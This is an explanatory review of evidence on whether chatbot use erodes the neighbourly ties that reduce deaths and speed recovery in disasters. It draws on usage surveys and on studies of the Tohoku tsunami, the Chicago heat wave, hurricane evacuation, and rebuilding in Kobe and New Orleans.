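# Whether AI companions and assistants weaken the local social ties that help communities through disasters

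## Social capital, local ties and the claim about AI

Social scientists use the term "social capital" for the networks, trust and norms of mutual help that let people act together. Disaster researchers use it to explain why one town loses fewer people than another in the same flood, or rebuilds sooner. A separate and much younger field studies people who talk with artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Both fields are relevant to whether people lose touch with the neighbours and nearby friends who would help them in an emergency when they turn to a chatbot for company, advice and practical help.

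Hardly any research addresses the whole question of whether AI companions and assistants weaken the local ties that help communities through disasters. Most studies cover one part of it, such as whether chatbot users see less of their friends or whether close-knit neighbourhoods fare better in earthquakes.

### Kinds of tie

Disaster researchers commonly divide social capital into bonding, bridging and linking ties. UNC School of Government's *The Primacy of Social Capital for Community Resilience* uses definitions from a 2015 article by Daniel Aldrich and Michelle Meyer. Bonding ties join people who are emotionally close, such as family and friends. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the city's Vietnamese-American community relied on these ties to look after its members (Aldrich et al., 2018).

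Bridging ties are looser and connect people from different social groups, such as different classes or races. A father who knows a family across town through a children's football team may hear from them that the school there has opened as a shelter. Linking ties connect ordinary residents with people in power, as when the secretary of a residents' association can ring the head of the council's drainage department. These ties can also do harm. Aldrich et al. report that communities around New Orleans used theirs to keep out "public bads", the facilities nobody wants next door, and so slowed recovery elsewhere.

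*Bonding, bridging, and linking*, a qualitative study of 40 New Orleans families after Katrina, found that residents, especially those on low incomes, drew on all three kinds of social capital to survive the storm, relocate and rebuild. Close ties mattered most for immediate support.

A weak tie is a relationship with an acquaintance rather than a close friend or relative, such as a neighbour whose surname you don't know or the pharmacist who knows your prescription. Weak ties and bridging ties overlap, but two accountants who nod to each other on the same well-off street have a weak tie that doesn't connect different social groups.

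In a disaster, physical distance matters as well as emotional closeness. A local tie is a relationship with someone near enough to help in person within hours. A sister 500 miles away is a bonding tie and can send money or phone the fire brigade, but only someone nearby, such as a neighbour, can carry a person down the stairs. Moving house can turn a local tie into a distant one, as happened to some New Orleans jazz musicians who moved to Chicago after the storm and never returned. Researchers studying AI can easily miss this distinction because their survey questions often concern "close relationships" or "friends and family" regardless of where those people live.

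Social infrastructure means the places where people form these ties, such as libraries, parks, cafés and community centres. At a branch library, for example, the same few pensioners might read the papers every Tuesday, and the staff notice when one is missing. Aldrich, quoted by the UNC School of Government, expects resilience to come from "bottom up responses built on local social networks" and urges communities to invest accordingly.

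Resilience is a community's ability to limit deaths and losses in a disaster and to recover afterwards. The UNC essay's author grew up in Blacksburg, Virginia, where a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in April 2007, and credits the town's recovery to its bonding and bridging ties. The account illustrates what researchers mean by resilience, but a resident's testimony cannot show what caused the recovery.

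### Companions and assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that someone uses mainly for information, advice and tasks. One program can be both, depending on how it is used. For example, a man might ask ChatGPT how to bleed a radiator and later turn to it for emotional support about his marriage.

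Most companion use seems to happen on general-purpose products. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these "companion users", 54% said they used ChatGPT most, 27% said Google's Gemini, and 1% said Character.AI, a service for conversation with invented characters. When asked how they saw AI, 45% described it as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, 38% as mostly a tool that they sometimes had friendly conversations with, and 17% as somewhat like a friend or confidante. Asked more directly later in the survey whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes.

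Researchers find the same overlap when they sort people's own descriptions of their chatbots. The coding scheme in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) allows one answer to count as several types of use, and its instructions list "helper, adviser, mentor" as an example of both productivity and relational use.

### How many people use AI, and for what

Forty-nine percent of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In August 2024, Pew found that 33% had ever used one. The most common purpose is searching for information, for which 42% of all adults use chatbots. Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work. A fifth of all adults get medical advice from them.

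Two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, against 23% of those aged 65 and over. AI could still affect the safety of older people who don't use it, through their ties to younger people who do. In a disaster, an 80-year-old who has never used a chatbot may depend on whether the 30-year-old upstairs, who uses one every day, knows that she lives there.

Estimates of social use vary much more. Rainie and Husser of Elon University put it at 27% of internet-using adults in May 2026. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that about 2% of messages in logs up to July 2025 were about relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 11% for a broader category. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives 6% for Claude.

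| Source | Counted in | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online | Any of seven social, emotional or personal uses in six months | 27% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | Topic is relationships or personal reflection | about 2% |
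| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages | "Expressing": neither asking nor doing, usually reflection, exploration or play | 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | User seeks personal guidance | about 6% |

Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from how the Elon survey defined its group. Entertainment was one of seven qualifying uses, and 66% of the group ticked it, so someone who used AI once for entertainment counts towards the 27%. The results for narrower uses are much closer to Pew's. Of the Elon group, 20% had used AI when lonely, or about 5% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. In the same group, 38% had used it for advice on personal matters, or about 10% of internet users, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice. The questions and samples differ (Pew recruits its panel from random postal addresses, while the polling firm YouGov matched members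 of its online panel to census data for Elon), but the two surveys differ little on comparable uses.

The log studies count messages, so they don't show how many users discuss relationships. Imagine a town with 100 ChatGPT users who each send 50 messages a week, 5,000 in all. If 2% concern relationships, that is 100 messages. Every user might have sent one, or two very lonely people might have sent 50 each. The share is the same in both cases, but they would matter very differently to a local community. The ChatGPT study also assigns each message a single topic, so a request for help with a letter to an angry neighbour could well be counted as writing.

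These low figures cover only companionship and emotional talk, but AI could also affect the local ties of people who use it for other things. Practical guidance made up about 28% of messages in the same ChatGPT logs, and that category includes how-to questions that a person might once have asked a neighbor.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that AI weakens communities in disasters needs each of these links to hold:

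1. **The contact link.** People who use AI heavily spend less time with other people, or ask them for help less often.
2. **The tie link.** With less contact and fewer requests, they end up with fewer or weaker local ties.
3. **The disaster link.** Communities with fewer or weaker local ties suffer more deaths and losses, and recover more slowly.

AI can reduce contact between people in two ways. Time displacement means spending hours with a technology that would otherwise have been spent with people, such as an evening with a chatbot instead of at the pub quiz. Help substitution means asking an AI for help that one would otherwise have asked a person for. Someone who asks a phone how to reset a broken boiler may save ten minutes but lose their only reason that month to knock on a neighbour's door. A study that measures only hours of use would miss this loss.

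The subtitle of *Living with AI Companions*, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human ...", comes close to stating the contact link. But the outcome is the user's well-being rather than local ties, and "human interaction" includes contact with people who live far away. An hour with a chatbot could replace a call to a cousin in another state, which would reduce contact without changing local ties, or an hour of television, which would not reduce contact.

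An effect also shrinks as it passes along a causal chain. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure among people. In an invented example, one SD more AI use lowers contact by 0.2 SD, one SD less contact weakens local ties by 0.2 SD, and one SD weaker ties worsens disaster outcomes by 0.2 SD. One SD more AI use would then worsen disaster outcomes by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 SD, which is too small for any ordinary study to detect. This calculation assumes that the effects are linear and that each person's habits don't affect anyone else's. Both assumptions may fail. Losing the one neighbour who holds your spare key could matter more than any average suggests, and if a whole street stops asking favours, the custom may disappear.

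The opposite claim is that AI strengthens local ties, and so helps communities through disasters, because it frees time, builds confidence and connects people. A tenant might draft a complaint to the council in twenty minutes and so have time to attend the residents' meeting. A shy newcomer might use AI to rehearse an introduction or translate a note for the family across the landing. Some answers to the Elon survey are consistent with this claim. According to the summary report, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and only 6% said their bot at times discourages them from talking with others. Given the choice, 59% would rather talk with friends and family and 11% with AI.

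When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how the technology affects their relationships with other people, 72% said it neither helps nor hurts, 13% said it helps and 15% said it hurts. This is weak evidence about the contact link and even weaker evidence about the tie link, because people may not notice that they have stopped asking for favours.

### What different studies can show

In the Elon data, 44% of companion users with two or fewer close relationships considered AI a friend, compared with 23% of those with six or more. A single survey cannot show which way the influence runs. AI may have displaced users' friendships, people with few friends may have turned to AI for company, or an illness that kept people at home may have led to both.

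A randomized experiment removes that doubt. In a deactivation experiment, for example, a researcher might recruit 1,000 chatbot users and toss a coin to decide whether each gives up chatbots for a month or carries on as usual. Because only chance separates the groups, they start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the group without chatbots then sees clearly more of its neighbours, giving up chatbots is the likely cause. However, experiments tend to last weeks, whereas a friendship between neighbours may take years to form or fade. They also usually change the habits of scattered individuals, so they provide little evidence about what happens when everyone on a street changes together, and researchers cannot randomly assign floods.

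Panel surveys follow the same people over months or years, so they can show whether heavier AI use came before or after a drop in contact. They also let researchers compare each person with their own past, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as shyness. But panel surveys cannot rule out that something else changed in between. A man who loses his job may see less of his workmates and talk more to a chatbot, and the data could then suggest that the chatbot reduced his contact. When a panel study reports that AI use "predicts" lower contact, this means only that the AI use came first.

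Area-level studies compare whole towns or neighbourhoods, for instance by counting the clubs and volunteers in each and the deaths each suffered in the same earthquake. They can use data on deaths in real disasters, and they can detect benefits to people with few ties of their own, as when a church group checks on every house in the street. But places with many clubs may also be richer or stand on higher ground, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. A pattern among towns also does not prove the same pattern among individuals, because a town with strong ties may lose fewer residents even if its best-connected residents are no more likely to survive than their neighbours.

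Experiments and panel studies mostly provide evidence about the contact link, and area comparisons about the disaster link. Studying both links together would require records of AI use and local ties across many places, gathered before a disaster. No study yet seems to have such records.

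## Whether neighbours' ties save lives during a disaster

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-east Japan set off a tsunami that killed more than 18,400 people. The first wave took about 40 minutes to arrive, so most people who could walk and believed the warning had time to reach high ground. Death rates still differed widely between towns. Aldrich (2011) put the dead and missing at 0.01% of the population in Matsushima and 6.4% in Minami Sanriku. Researchers have since asked whether ties among neighbours explain part of that difference, and their findings make up much of the evidence on whether such ties save lives in disasters.

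### What neighbours do in the first hours

Neighbours can warn each other of danger. Aldrich and Metaxa describe the Brooks family, who escaped a fire because a neighbour stepped in. When the family returned, their home had burned down. Official alerts reach far more people, and an AI assistant could relay them, but a neighbour at the door can also see whether the person inside is getting up to leave.

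Ye and Aldrich report in *Substitute or Complement* that in Tohoku, the region the tsunami struck, neighbours and volunteer firefighters went into houses and hospital rooms to fetch people who couldn't leave without help. They carried people out on their backs, sat them on mopeds or drove them uphill. To do that in 40 minutes, a rescuer must already know who lives where and who can't manage the stairs.

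Neighbours also do much of the digging after a disaster. Behavioral Scientist's *When Everything Falls Apart, Can Communities Come Together?* cites a study of 38 landslides in which neighbours found 77% of the people who were rescued. This shows how much rescue depends on whoever is nearest. It is weaker evidence that ties matter, since people might also dig for neighbours they had never spoken to.

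Neighbours also influence one another's decisions about whether to evacuate. *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies of hurricane evacuation, lists other people's behaviour among the few consistent influences on whether a household leaves, along with official warnings and living in a mobile home. Seeing neighbours load their cars encourages a household to leave, but it is encouraged to stay if they are putting up shutters.

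### Comparing towns and neighbourhoods after the tsunami

Aldrich and Sawada (2015), in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, compared 133 villages, towns and cities on Tohoku's Pacific side, where between zero and ten per cent of residents died. They concluded that the height of the wave, social capital, and support for the Liberal Democratic Party, which had long governed Japan, strongly influenced the death rate.

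Aldrich and Sawada used the local crime rate as a proxy for social capital, as Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*. Places with less crime counted as having more social capital. But crime depends on much else. A port with bars and a ferry terminal may have more theft than an inland farming village, and also more people on low ground on a Friday afternoon, when the earthquake struck, however well its residents get on. Aldrich and Sawada had data on geography, population and infrastructure to adjust for such differences, but with 133 places they could separate only a limited number of them.

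Ye and Aldrich went down to a finer scale, covering all 561 registered neighbourhoods that the water reached, with about 1,364 residents each on average. They built an index of social capital from three counts per 1,000 residents:

- community halls, called *kōminkan*, where people meet and take classes
- public facilities such as libraries, gyms and gardens
- non-profit organisations

They then adjusted for the height of the wave and the seawall, the distance from the sea to the nearest mountain, the share of older residents and several other factors. A one-unit higher score on the index was associated with mortality 0.26 percentage points lower, compared with an average mortality of 2.3%.

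The SD of the index is 1.17 units, so a neighbourhood one SD above another would have mortality about 0.3 points lower (0.26 × 1.17). In a neighbourhood of average size and average mortality, that means about 28 deaths instead of 32, which is a large difference for one small place. But mortality varied widely, with an SD of 3.85 points, so the effect is only about 0.08 SD. The invented causal chain in the previous section used 0.2 for this link, so with these figures any effect of AI use on disaster deaths would be smaller than in that example.

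It is also unclear what the index measures. None of the three counts shows whether people know or trust their neighbours. A community hall may also serve as an evacuation shelter, and the Japanese category of non-profits includes medical and welfare organisations, whose paid staff can carry people out. Aida and colleagues mention that care-home staff did this in the city of Iwanuma. Counting per head can also give very small places high values. The highest figure for halls, 45 per 1,000 residents, is equivalent to one hall for 22 people. Index values range from −0.5 to 14.4, so most neighbourhoods must have similar values near the bottom of the range, and a few tiny places could strongly affect the result.

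Ye and Aldrich also controlled for the share of residents who had lived in the same neighbourhood five years earlier. Many people get to know their neighbours through long residence, yet neighbourhoods with more long-standing residents had higher mortality. Perhaps these were old fishing settlements close to the water, or perhaps people who had sat through many false alarms in the same house were slower to leave it. A researcher who had used this variable to measure social capital would have reached the opposite conclusion, that social ties increase mortality.

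In four of the five statistical models that Ye and Aldrich tried, the benefit was concentrated in neighbourhoods of low socioeconomic status, meaning those with less schooling and more work in industries such as farming and fishing. In these neighbourhoods, a one-unit increase in the index was associated with a fall of 0.68 points, compared with 0.26 overall. Ye and Aldrich suggest that people there had more reason to rely on one another before the wave. They found no clear effect in better-off neighbourhoods.

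Ye and Aldrich also report that only older people benefited, with mortality falling 0.52 points per unit among those aged 65 and over. This finding is less certain because the paper seems to mix units. It gives average mortality as 4.629 for older residents, which is a percentage, and as 0.013 for younger ones, which makes sense only as a proportion (1.3%). The reported age gap, 4.616 points, is exactly the first number minus the second. If they compared the groups on those scales, any benefit to younger people would have looked a hundred times too small. A rough calculation from the overall result suggests that one unit was associated with about 11% fewer deaths in both groups. Older people would still have gained more in absolute terms, because their death rate was much higher.

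### Older residents of Iwanuma

Aida and colleagues could study individuals because a national study of ageing had surveyed people aged 65 and over in Iwanuma in August 2010, seven months before the tsunami. The survey asked about their health, their households and how often they met friends. The tsunami flooded the city's coastal district, where 860 of the respondents lived, and 33 of them died that day. Because the survey came first, memories of the disaster could not have biased the answers.

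Aida and colleagues did not find that seeing friends protected people on the day of the disaster. After adjustment for age, health, distance from the coast and other differences, the odds of dying were 2.06 times as high for people who met friends as for people who met none. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 8.23, so the data fit anything from about half the odds of death to about eight times the odds.

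The range is so wide because few people died. Three of the 95 people who met no friends died, as did 22 of the 686 who met some, which is 3.2% of each group. (The others who died had left the question blank.) If two more of the isolated group had died, their death rate would have been 5.3%, and friendship would have looked protective. The finding that people who lived with others died more often than people who lived alone is just as uncertain, since only one of the 68 who lived alone died. Distance from the sea mattered far more. The odds of dying for people who lived within 500 metres of the sea were about 23 times those for people two kilometres or more away, and that result is clear even with only 33 deaths.

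The pattern changed over the next three years, when another 95 survivors died. At any given time, those who had met friends before the disaster were dying at less than half the rate of those who had not (hazard ratio 0.46, interval 0.26 to 0.82). This agrees with a lot of earlier research on social ties and health in ordinary times. Illness may explain some of the difference, because people who are close to death often stop going out, though Aida and colleagues adjusted for disability and several diseases.

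If ties did raise the risk on the day, they could have done so in several ways. A man who drives back towards the shore to collect his mother may meet the wave on the road. A family may wait until everyone is home before leaving. Someone who can't walk far may wait for a neighbour who is stuck in traffic. A group may also persuade itself to stay. The year before, people in the same district had evacuated under the highest level of tsunami alert, but the sea never reached land, and it didn't after a lesser alert two days before the disaster either. A household that remembered those alerts could easily agree that this one would end the same way. Aida and colleagues raise all of these possibilities, but their survey did not record what people did that afternoon, so it can't show which occurred.

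The Iwanuma result contradicts the neighbourhood comparisons less than it seems to. If a well-connected woman warns 39 houses on her street and drowns on the way to the fortieth, a comparison of areas would include the lives her warnings saved, while a study of individuals would link her ties only to her own death. Aida and colleagues compared people within a single district, where a benefit shared among neighbours would hardly show.

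### The Chicago heat wave

Neighbours' ties should be most likely to save lives in a heat wave, because heat kills over days and checking on someone in a hot flat carries almost no risk to the visitor. In July 1995, Chicago reached 106°F (41°C) and had 739 more deaths in a week than usual. Almost three quarters of the victims were over 65, and many died alone.

*Heat-related deaths during the July 1995 heat wave in Chicago* (1996) compared 339 people who had died with 339 survivors of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. The odds of death from heat were 2.3 times as high for people who lived alone and 6.7 times as high for those who did not leave home each day. The odds were lower for people who had friends in the area or took part in group activities. Poor health accounts for some of this, since bedridden people don't go out, but the figure for living alone was the same after adjusting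 for other risks. A working air conditioner cut the odds by about 70%, and so did access to transport.

The sociologist Eric Klinenberg argued in the book *Heat Wave* that the neighbourhood mattered too. The case rests largely on two adjoining districts, North Lawndale, which was almost entirely Black, and Little Village, which was mostly Latino. Klinenberg told PBS that they had almost identical rates of older people living alone and living in poverty. *Hot in the City* (Healy, 2005), a review of the book, reports that 19 people died in North Lawndale (40 per 100,000) and three in Little Village (4 per 100,000). Little Village had busy pavements and air-conditioned shops where older people could sit. North Lawndale had empty lots and a lot of violent crime, and many of its older residents were afraid to go out.

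Many people in Chicago credited Latino family ties instead. Klinenberg disagreed, partly because the older white residents who remained from when Little Village was Polish also fared better than people in North Lawndale, though they had little in common with their new neighbours. A second pair of districts, Englewood and Auburn Gresham, were both poor and mostly Black, yet CNU's *Safety and community* gives their death rates as 33 and 3 per 100,000. In a passage published by Revitalization, Klinenberg writes that older people in Auburn Gresham belonged to block clubs and that residents "knew who they had to keep tabs on".

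Healy finds the argument plausible but doubts that one matched pair is enough evidence for it. Klinenberg looked for similar districts with different outcomes, and a city of Chicago's size will contain some pairs like that for all kinds of reasons. Healy also points out that a slightly milder heat wave a few weeks later killed very few people, after the city had improved its response. The neighbourhoods can hardly have changed in that time.

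Christopher Browning, Kathleen Cagney and two other sociologists tested the idea with data from across the city. They looked at the state of local businesses and at "collective efficacy", meaning how much residents trust, help and feel responsible for one another. Ohio State University's *Heat Waves Kill In Areas Without Businesses To Draw Out Elderly* (2006) summarises the results. During the heat wave, more people died where shops were boarded up or where mostly bars and liquor stores remained. Those areas had no excess deaths in the July weeks of other years. Collective efficacy made no difference to how older people fared in the heat wave, although the same team had found that it helped people in poor neighbourhoods at other times.

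This casts doubt on the claim that trust among neighbours saves lives, because collective efficacy is a much closer measure of social capital than a crime rate or a count of gyms. Browning thinks the neighbours would have helped but did not realise how much danger older people were in until it was too late. Heat leaves no rubble to dig people out of, and the home of an older person in danger can look much as it does on any other day. The habit of going out seems to have protected people, and it requires somewhere to go but not necessarily a friend. An older person who gave up the daily trip to the shops, for whatever reason, would lose that protection even on a friendly street.

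During the next severe heat wave, in 1999, the city checked on vulnerable residents itself instead of relying on neighbours. Klinenberg told the University of Chicago Press that officials phoned older residents, ran free buses to cooling centres and sent police officers and city workers to knock on the doors of those who lived alone. That year 110 people died. The two heat waves were not equally severe, so the visits can't be credited with the whole drop in deaths since the earlier one, but they show that officials can do some of what neighbours do.

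### Leaving or staying in a hurricane

Forecasters can usually predict a hurricane days ahead, and the safest course for people on low ground is to leave. Strong local ties could do harm in this situation if people who feel well looked after at home see less reason to go.

Metaxa-Kakavouli, Maas and Aldrich (2018), in *How Social Ties Influence Hurricane Evacuation Behavior*, found some evidence that social ties affect whether people evacuate, using records of Facebook users' locations before three hurricanes in 2017. They counted users as evacuees if their average distance from home was at least 50 miles between the first evacuation call and the storm's arrival. In hurricanes Harvey and Irma, the odds of leaving for users with the most Facebook friends were about 60% of the odds for those with the fewest. But users with the most friends of friends, a sign of a wide and varied network, had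 twice the odds of leaving before Harvey and 3.5 times the odds before Irma. Users who followed more than two politicians, the study's measure of linking ties, were about a third more likely to leave.

Those two results need reading together because the statistical model in effect compares users whose wider networks are the same size. People with more friends usually have more friends of friends, so when two users' wider networks are the same size, the one with more direct friends has friends who mostly know the same people. The study therefore suggests that people in close, inward-looking circles were more likely to stay, while those with contacts elsewhere were more likely to leave, perhaps because one of those contacts had a spare room. Income may also explain part of this, since people with friends in several cities can often afford petrol and a hotel, but the study had no data on income.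 It also missed short journeys, so someone who walked uphill to spend the night with a neighbour would count as having stayed, even though knowing that neighbour had helped them avoid the water.

Surveys give no clear answer. *Evacuation Decision-Making during Hurricane Matthew* (Collins, Ersing and Polen, 2017) found that Floridians who stayed had more dependable relationships than those who left. Much the same team repeated the survey a year later for Hurricane Irma. *The Effects of Social Connections on Evacuation Decision Making during Hurricane Irma* (Collins, Ersing and colleagues) found that dependability made no difference, but that evacuees had denser and more varied networks. The Facebook data for Irma had linked denser networks with staying, and the results may conflict because the two studies measured density differently.

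Nowlin and Wehde (2021), in *Social Capital and Hurricane Warning Response*, asked 1,450 residents of the southern US coast what they would do after a hurricane warning. People with stronger bonding ties were more likely to say they would evacuate and also more likely to say they would shelter at home. They were more willing to leave if friends or family urged them to. Close ties may make people more likely to do something, and what they do then depends on the advice they get.

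People tend to play down their neighbours' influence. In *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County*, Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues (2026) surveyed Floridians after hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck two weeks apart in 2024. Among those who had stayed at home despite a mandatory evacuation order, 68% said neighbours had not influenced their decision about Helene, and 52% said the same about Milton. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which other people's behaviour was a consistent influence. People may copy their neighbours without noticing, or neighbours may act alike because they are looking at the same forecast.

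### Which hazards reward ties

Local ties help most when someone can't get out alone and a helper can reach them without much danger. After an earthquake or a landslide, the need is obvious and neighbours are closest. In a heat wave, visiting is safe, but somebody has to realise that a visit is needed, and too few people did in Chicago in 1995. A loss of local ties would therefore probably do the most harm in these disasters, especially to people who are old, ill or alone.

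The effect of ties is more mixed in a tsunami. Warning the house next door takes little time, but someone who goes back for a neighbour can die too. The neighbourhood figures suggest that ties saved more lives than they cost in Tohoku, if the index measures ties at all, and the 33 deaths in Iwanuma are too few to be good evidence against this.

The case for local ties is weakest in hurricanes, at least for people who have a car and can afford to leave. A relative 200 miles inland may be more useful to them than a helpful neighbour, and close ties with neighbours may keep them from evacuating. For someone who can't drive, a neighbour who can take them along still matters most.

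## Whether social capital speeds recovery afterwards

Rescue is over within days, but rebuilding a town takes years and involves insurers, builders and government agencies as well as neighbours. *Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery* (Aldrich, 2012) describes three ways social ties could still help.

Social ties can help recovery by providing informal insurance, in which people who know each other lend or give what they would normally buy or claim on insurance. After Hurricane Katrina closed shops, petrol stations and hotels in New Orleans, neighbours borrowed tools, fuel and places to stay while they worked on their houses. Masayuki Kimura, a baker in the Japanese town of Rikuzentakata, lost his shop to the 2011 tsunami but still owed $370,000 in business loans. When he started again with second-hand equipment, many of his suppliers refused payment.

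This kind of insurance is less reliable in a disaster, which can also harm the people who would provide the help. A neighbour whose own house is flooded has no spare room to offer. Concern Worldwide's *Evidence Synthesis on Social Capital and Resilience* (2025) finds the best evidence of a benefit in savings and income schemes, which protect people against small shocks but may do less in a crisis that affects the whole community.

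Social ties also affect whether people return home after a disaster. A family may not want to rebuild on an empty street with no school or shop, so each household waits to see what the others do. People who are still in touch can agree to return together. Aldrich reports that survivors with more family, friends or work in their old neighbourhood are more likely to return and to press for what they want there.

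Finally, some tasks need nearly everyone to take part. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, the city offered to remove a condominium's debris if all the owners signed up, but some groups of owners never got everyone to do so. In Village de L'Est, in the north-east of New Orleans, residents persuaded the electricity company to restart their supply. Ties to officials help with such efforts, and Aldrich told the website Resilience that this "linking" is how people get the authorities to respond.

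### Recovery in Tokyo, Kobe, Tamil Nadu and New Orleans

The earthquake of September 1923 killed more than 140,000 people and levelled about 40% of Tokyo. Aldrich used local police records to study why some neighbourhoods regained residents afterwards while others lost them. As proxies for social capital, he used the number of political demonstrations in a neighbourhood each year and turnout in municipal elections.

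Aldrich matched neighbourhoods that were alike in damage, wealth and size but differed in how often people demonstrated. Those with more demonstrations than average had a population return about 2% higher. In a separate model that held damage, population density and pawnshop lending (a sign of how much credit residents could get) constant, neighbourhoods with high turnout grew far faster than those with low turnout.

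The timing weakens this result. Japan gave all men the vote only in 1925, so turnout under the new rules was recorded after the earthquake, and a neighbourhood may have voted and marched more because it was already recovering. Population growth also counts newcomers, so a district could appear to recover well even if few of its former residents returned.

In Kobe, the districts of Mano and Mikura both had ageing residents, narrow streets and old wooden houses. Mano also had a long history of campaigning, first about pollution and green space. When fires broke out after the earthquake and the hydrants had too little pressure, people in Mano formed a bucket line, while in Mikura, according to the case study that Aldrich cites, residents watched their homes burn. *A Janus-Faced Resource*, by Aldrich, Page-Tan and Fraser, reports that Mano later regained much more of its original population than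 Mikura.

Kobe shows why it is hard to account for damage when measuring how social ties affect recovery. If Mano burned less because its residents fought the fires, comparing only equally damaged districts would leave out part of the benefit of their ties. But if Mano burned less because the wind was more favourable, ignoring damage would attribute the effects of luck to those ties. A comparison of two districts can't show which explanation is right.

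Aldrich and colleagues report that after the 2004 tsunami in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, hamlets with both bonding and linking ties received more aid and had a larger share of new and rebuilt homes. Families with only bonding ties stayed in shelters longer and had less to rebuild with. In a survey of 187 households in eastern Sri Lanka, connections with aid organisations also helped families get food, water and shelter. This finding is close to circular, since a family in contact with an aid organisation is bound to find it easier to get aid. Ties centred on relatives sometimes went with a gloomier view of the recovery. In Chile, *Social capital in post disaster recovery trajectories* (2016) followed organisations of small-scale fishers after the 2010 tsunami and also found that linking ties were critical.

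The Vietnamese-American community around the Mary Queen of Vietnam church in Village de L'Est is probably the best-known case. By spring 2007, over 90% of its members had returned, compared with fewer than half of the neighbourhood's African-American residents. Members divided up the work before they went back so they could manage without city services. Once home, they forced the closure of a landfill that the city had reopened for storm debris.

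Neither money nor flooding easily explains this gap. The Vietnamese residents had comparatively little money or schooling, and both groups lived in the same part of the city. But the groups may have differed in how many people owned their homes, and many older Vietnamese residents had already rebuilt their lives once as refugees. The case also shows that bonding ties can do little for people outside the group, since most of the African-American residents were still away even though their Vietnamese neighbours were well organised.

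Another New Orleans comparison is much easier to explain by income. Researchers interviewed 100 people from the Lower Ninth Ward, which was mostly poor and Black, and 100 from Lakeview, which was mostly well-off and white. People from the Lower Ninth Ward took more than twice as long to return and were about one seventh as likely to contact a neighbour. They could also call on less help from outside the flooded area, and such help matters more when neighbours have lost their homes too.

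Return is also an imperfect measure of recovery. A family that settles in Houston counts as a loss to New Orleans but may be doing well. *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats* notes that moving after a disaster is usually associated with worse health, but that some people became healthier after moving away from places with chronic hazards. Strong local ties could draw such people back to those hazards.

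### Depression among survivors in Iwanuma

Researchers repeated the Iwanuma survey two and a half years after the tsunami, so they could see how the same people had changed.

*Pre-disaster social support is protective for onset of post-disaster depression* (Sasaki, Aida and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,293 people who were not depressed at the first survey. By the second, about 16% had developed depressive symptoms, compared with 12% of participants elsewhere in Japan. People who had both given and received emotional and practical help before the disaster had a 30% lower risk of developing symptoms than everyone else (95% confidence interval 12% to 44%), after adjustment for age, income, living alone and losses in the disaster.

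Part of that difference may have existed before the tsunami. On a 15-point scale of depressive symptoms, people who later became depressed had averaged 2.4 beforehand, against 1.5 for the rest. The main model did not adjust for this, and people whose mood is already getting worse may well see less of others. The help could also have come from a husband or a daughter rather than a neighbour.

It is also unclear whether support reduced the disaster's effect on depression or simply benefits older people in any year. Damage and bereavement raised the risk of depression by 34% among people with full support and by 70% among the others, but the groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

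Sasaki, Tsuji and colleagues (2020), in *Neighborhood Ties Reduced Depressive Symptoms in Older Disaster Survivors*, looked specifically at neighbours. They counted as having ties anyone who often stopped to chat with neighbours, or who borrowed, lent and exchanged help with them. People who only exchanged greetings counted as having no ties. The table compares changes in depression scores with those of the 71% who had no ties at either survey.

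| Ties before the tsunami | Ties afterwards | Share of people | Difference in change of score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 8% | −0.39 (−0.72 to −0.06) |
| Yes | No | 11% | +0.15 (−0.15 to +0.45) |
| Yes | Yes | 10% | +0.01 (−0.28 to +0.30) |

Only people who had formed new ties had better scores, by about 0.17 SD. People who had known their neighbours all along scored no better than people who never had. This gives little support to the idea that ties built before a disaster protect people's mood afterwards, although average scores were the same in 2013 as in 2010, so there was little harm to protect against. New ties may have improved people's mood, but people who felt better may also have started chatting more. Sasaki and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

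### Moving neighbours together

Recovery plans can unintentionally break up social ties. After the Kobe earthquake, officials rushed many older survivors into long-term housing far from their friends, and more than 240 people died alone in their new flats. In Iwanuma, survivors could move with their whole community into a village of prefabricated temporary homes, or move individually, through a housing lottery or by finding a place themselves.

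*Residential relocation and change in social capital* (Hikichi, Sawada and colleagues, 2017) compared 79 older people who moved as a group with 96 who moved individually, using each person's answers from before the tsunami as a baseline. Group movers met friends and joined in clubs more than before, while individual movers did less of both. The group movers' average for meeting friends rose from 3.9 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. Among only the people from the flooded area, the group movers' increase remained, but the individual movers' decline was no longer clear.

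Trust, attachment to the area and belief in mutual help fell among individual movers. Among group movers they did not improve and may have fallen slightly. The temporary homes were cramped and gave little privacy, so people may have met more often partly because they could hardly avoid each other. The survey also didn't record whether the friends they met were old or new.

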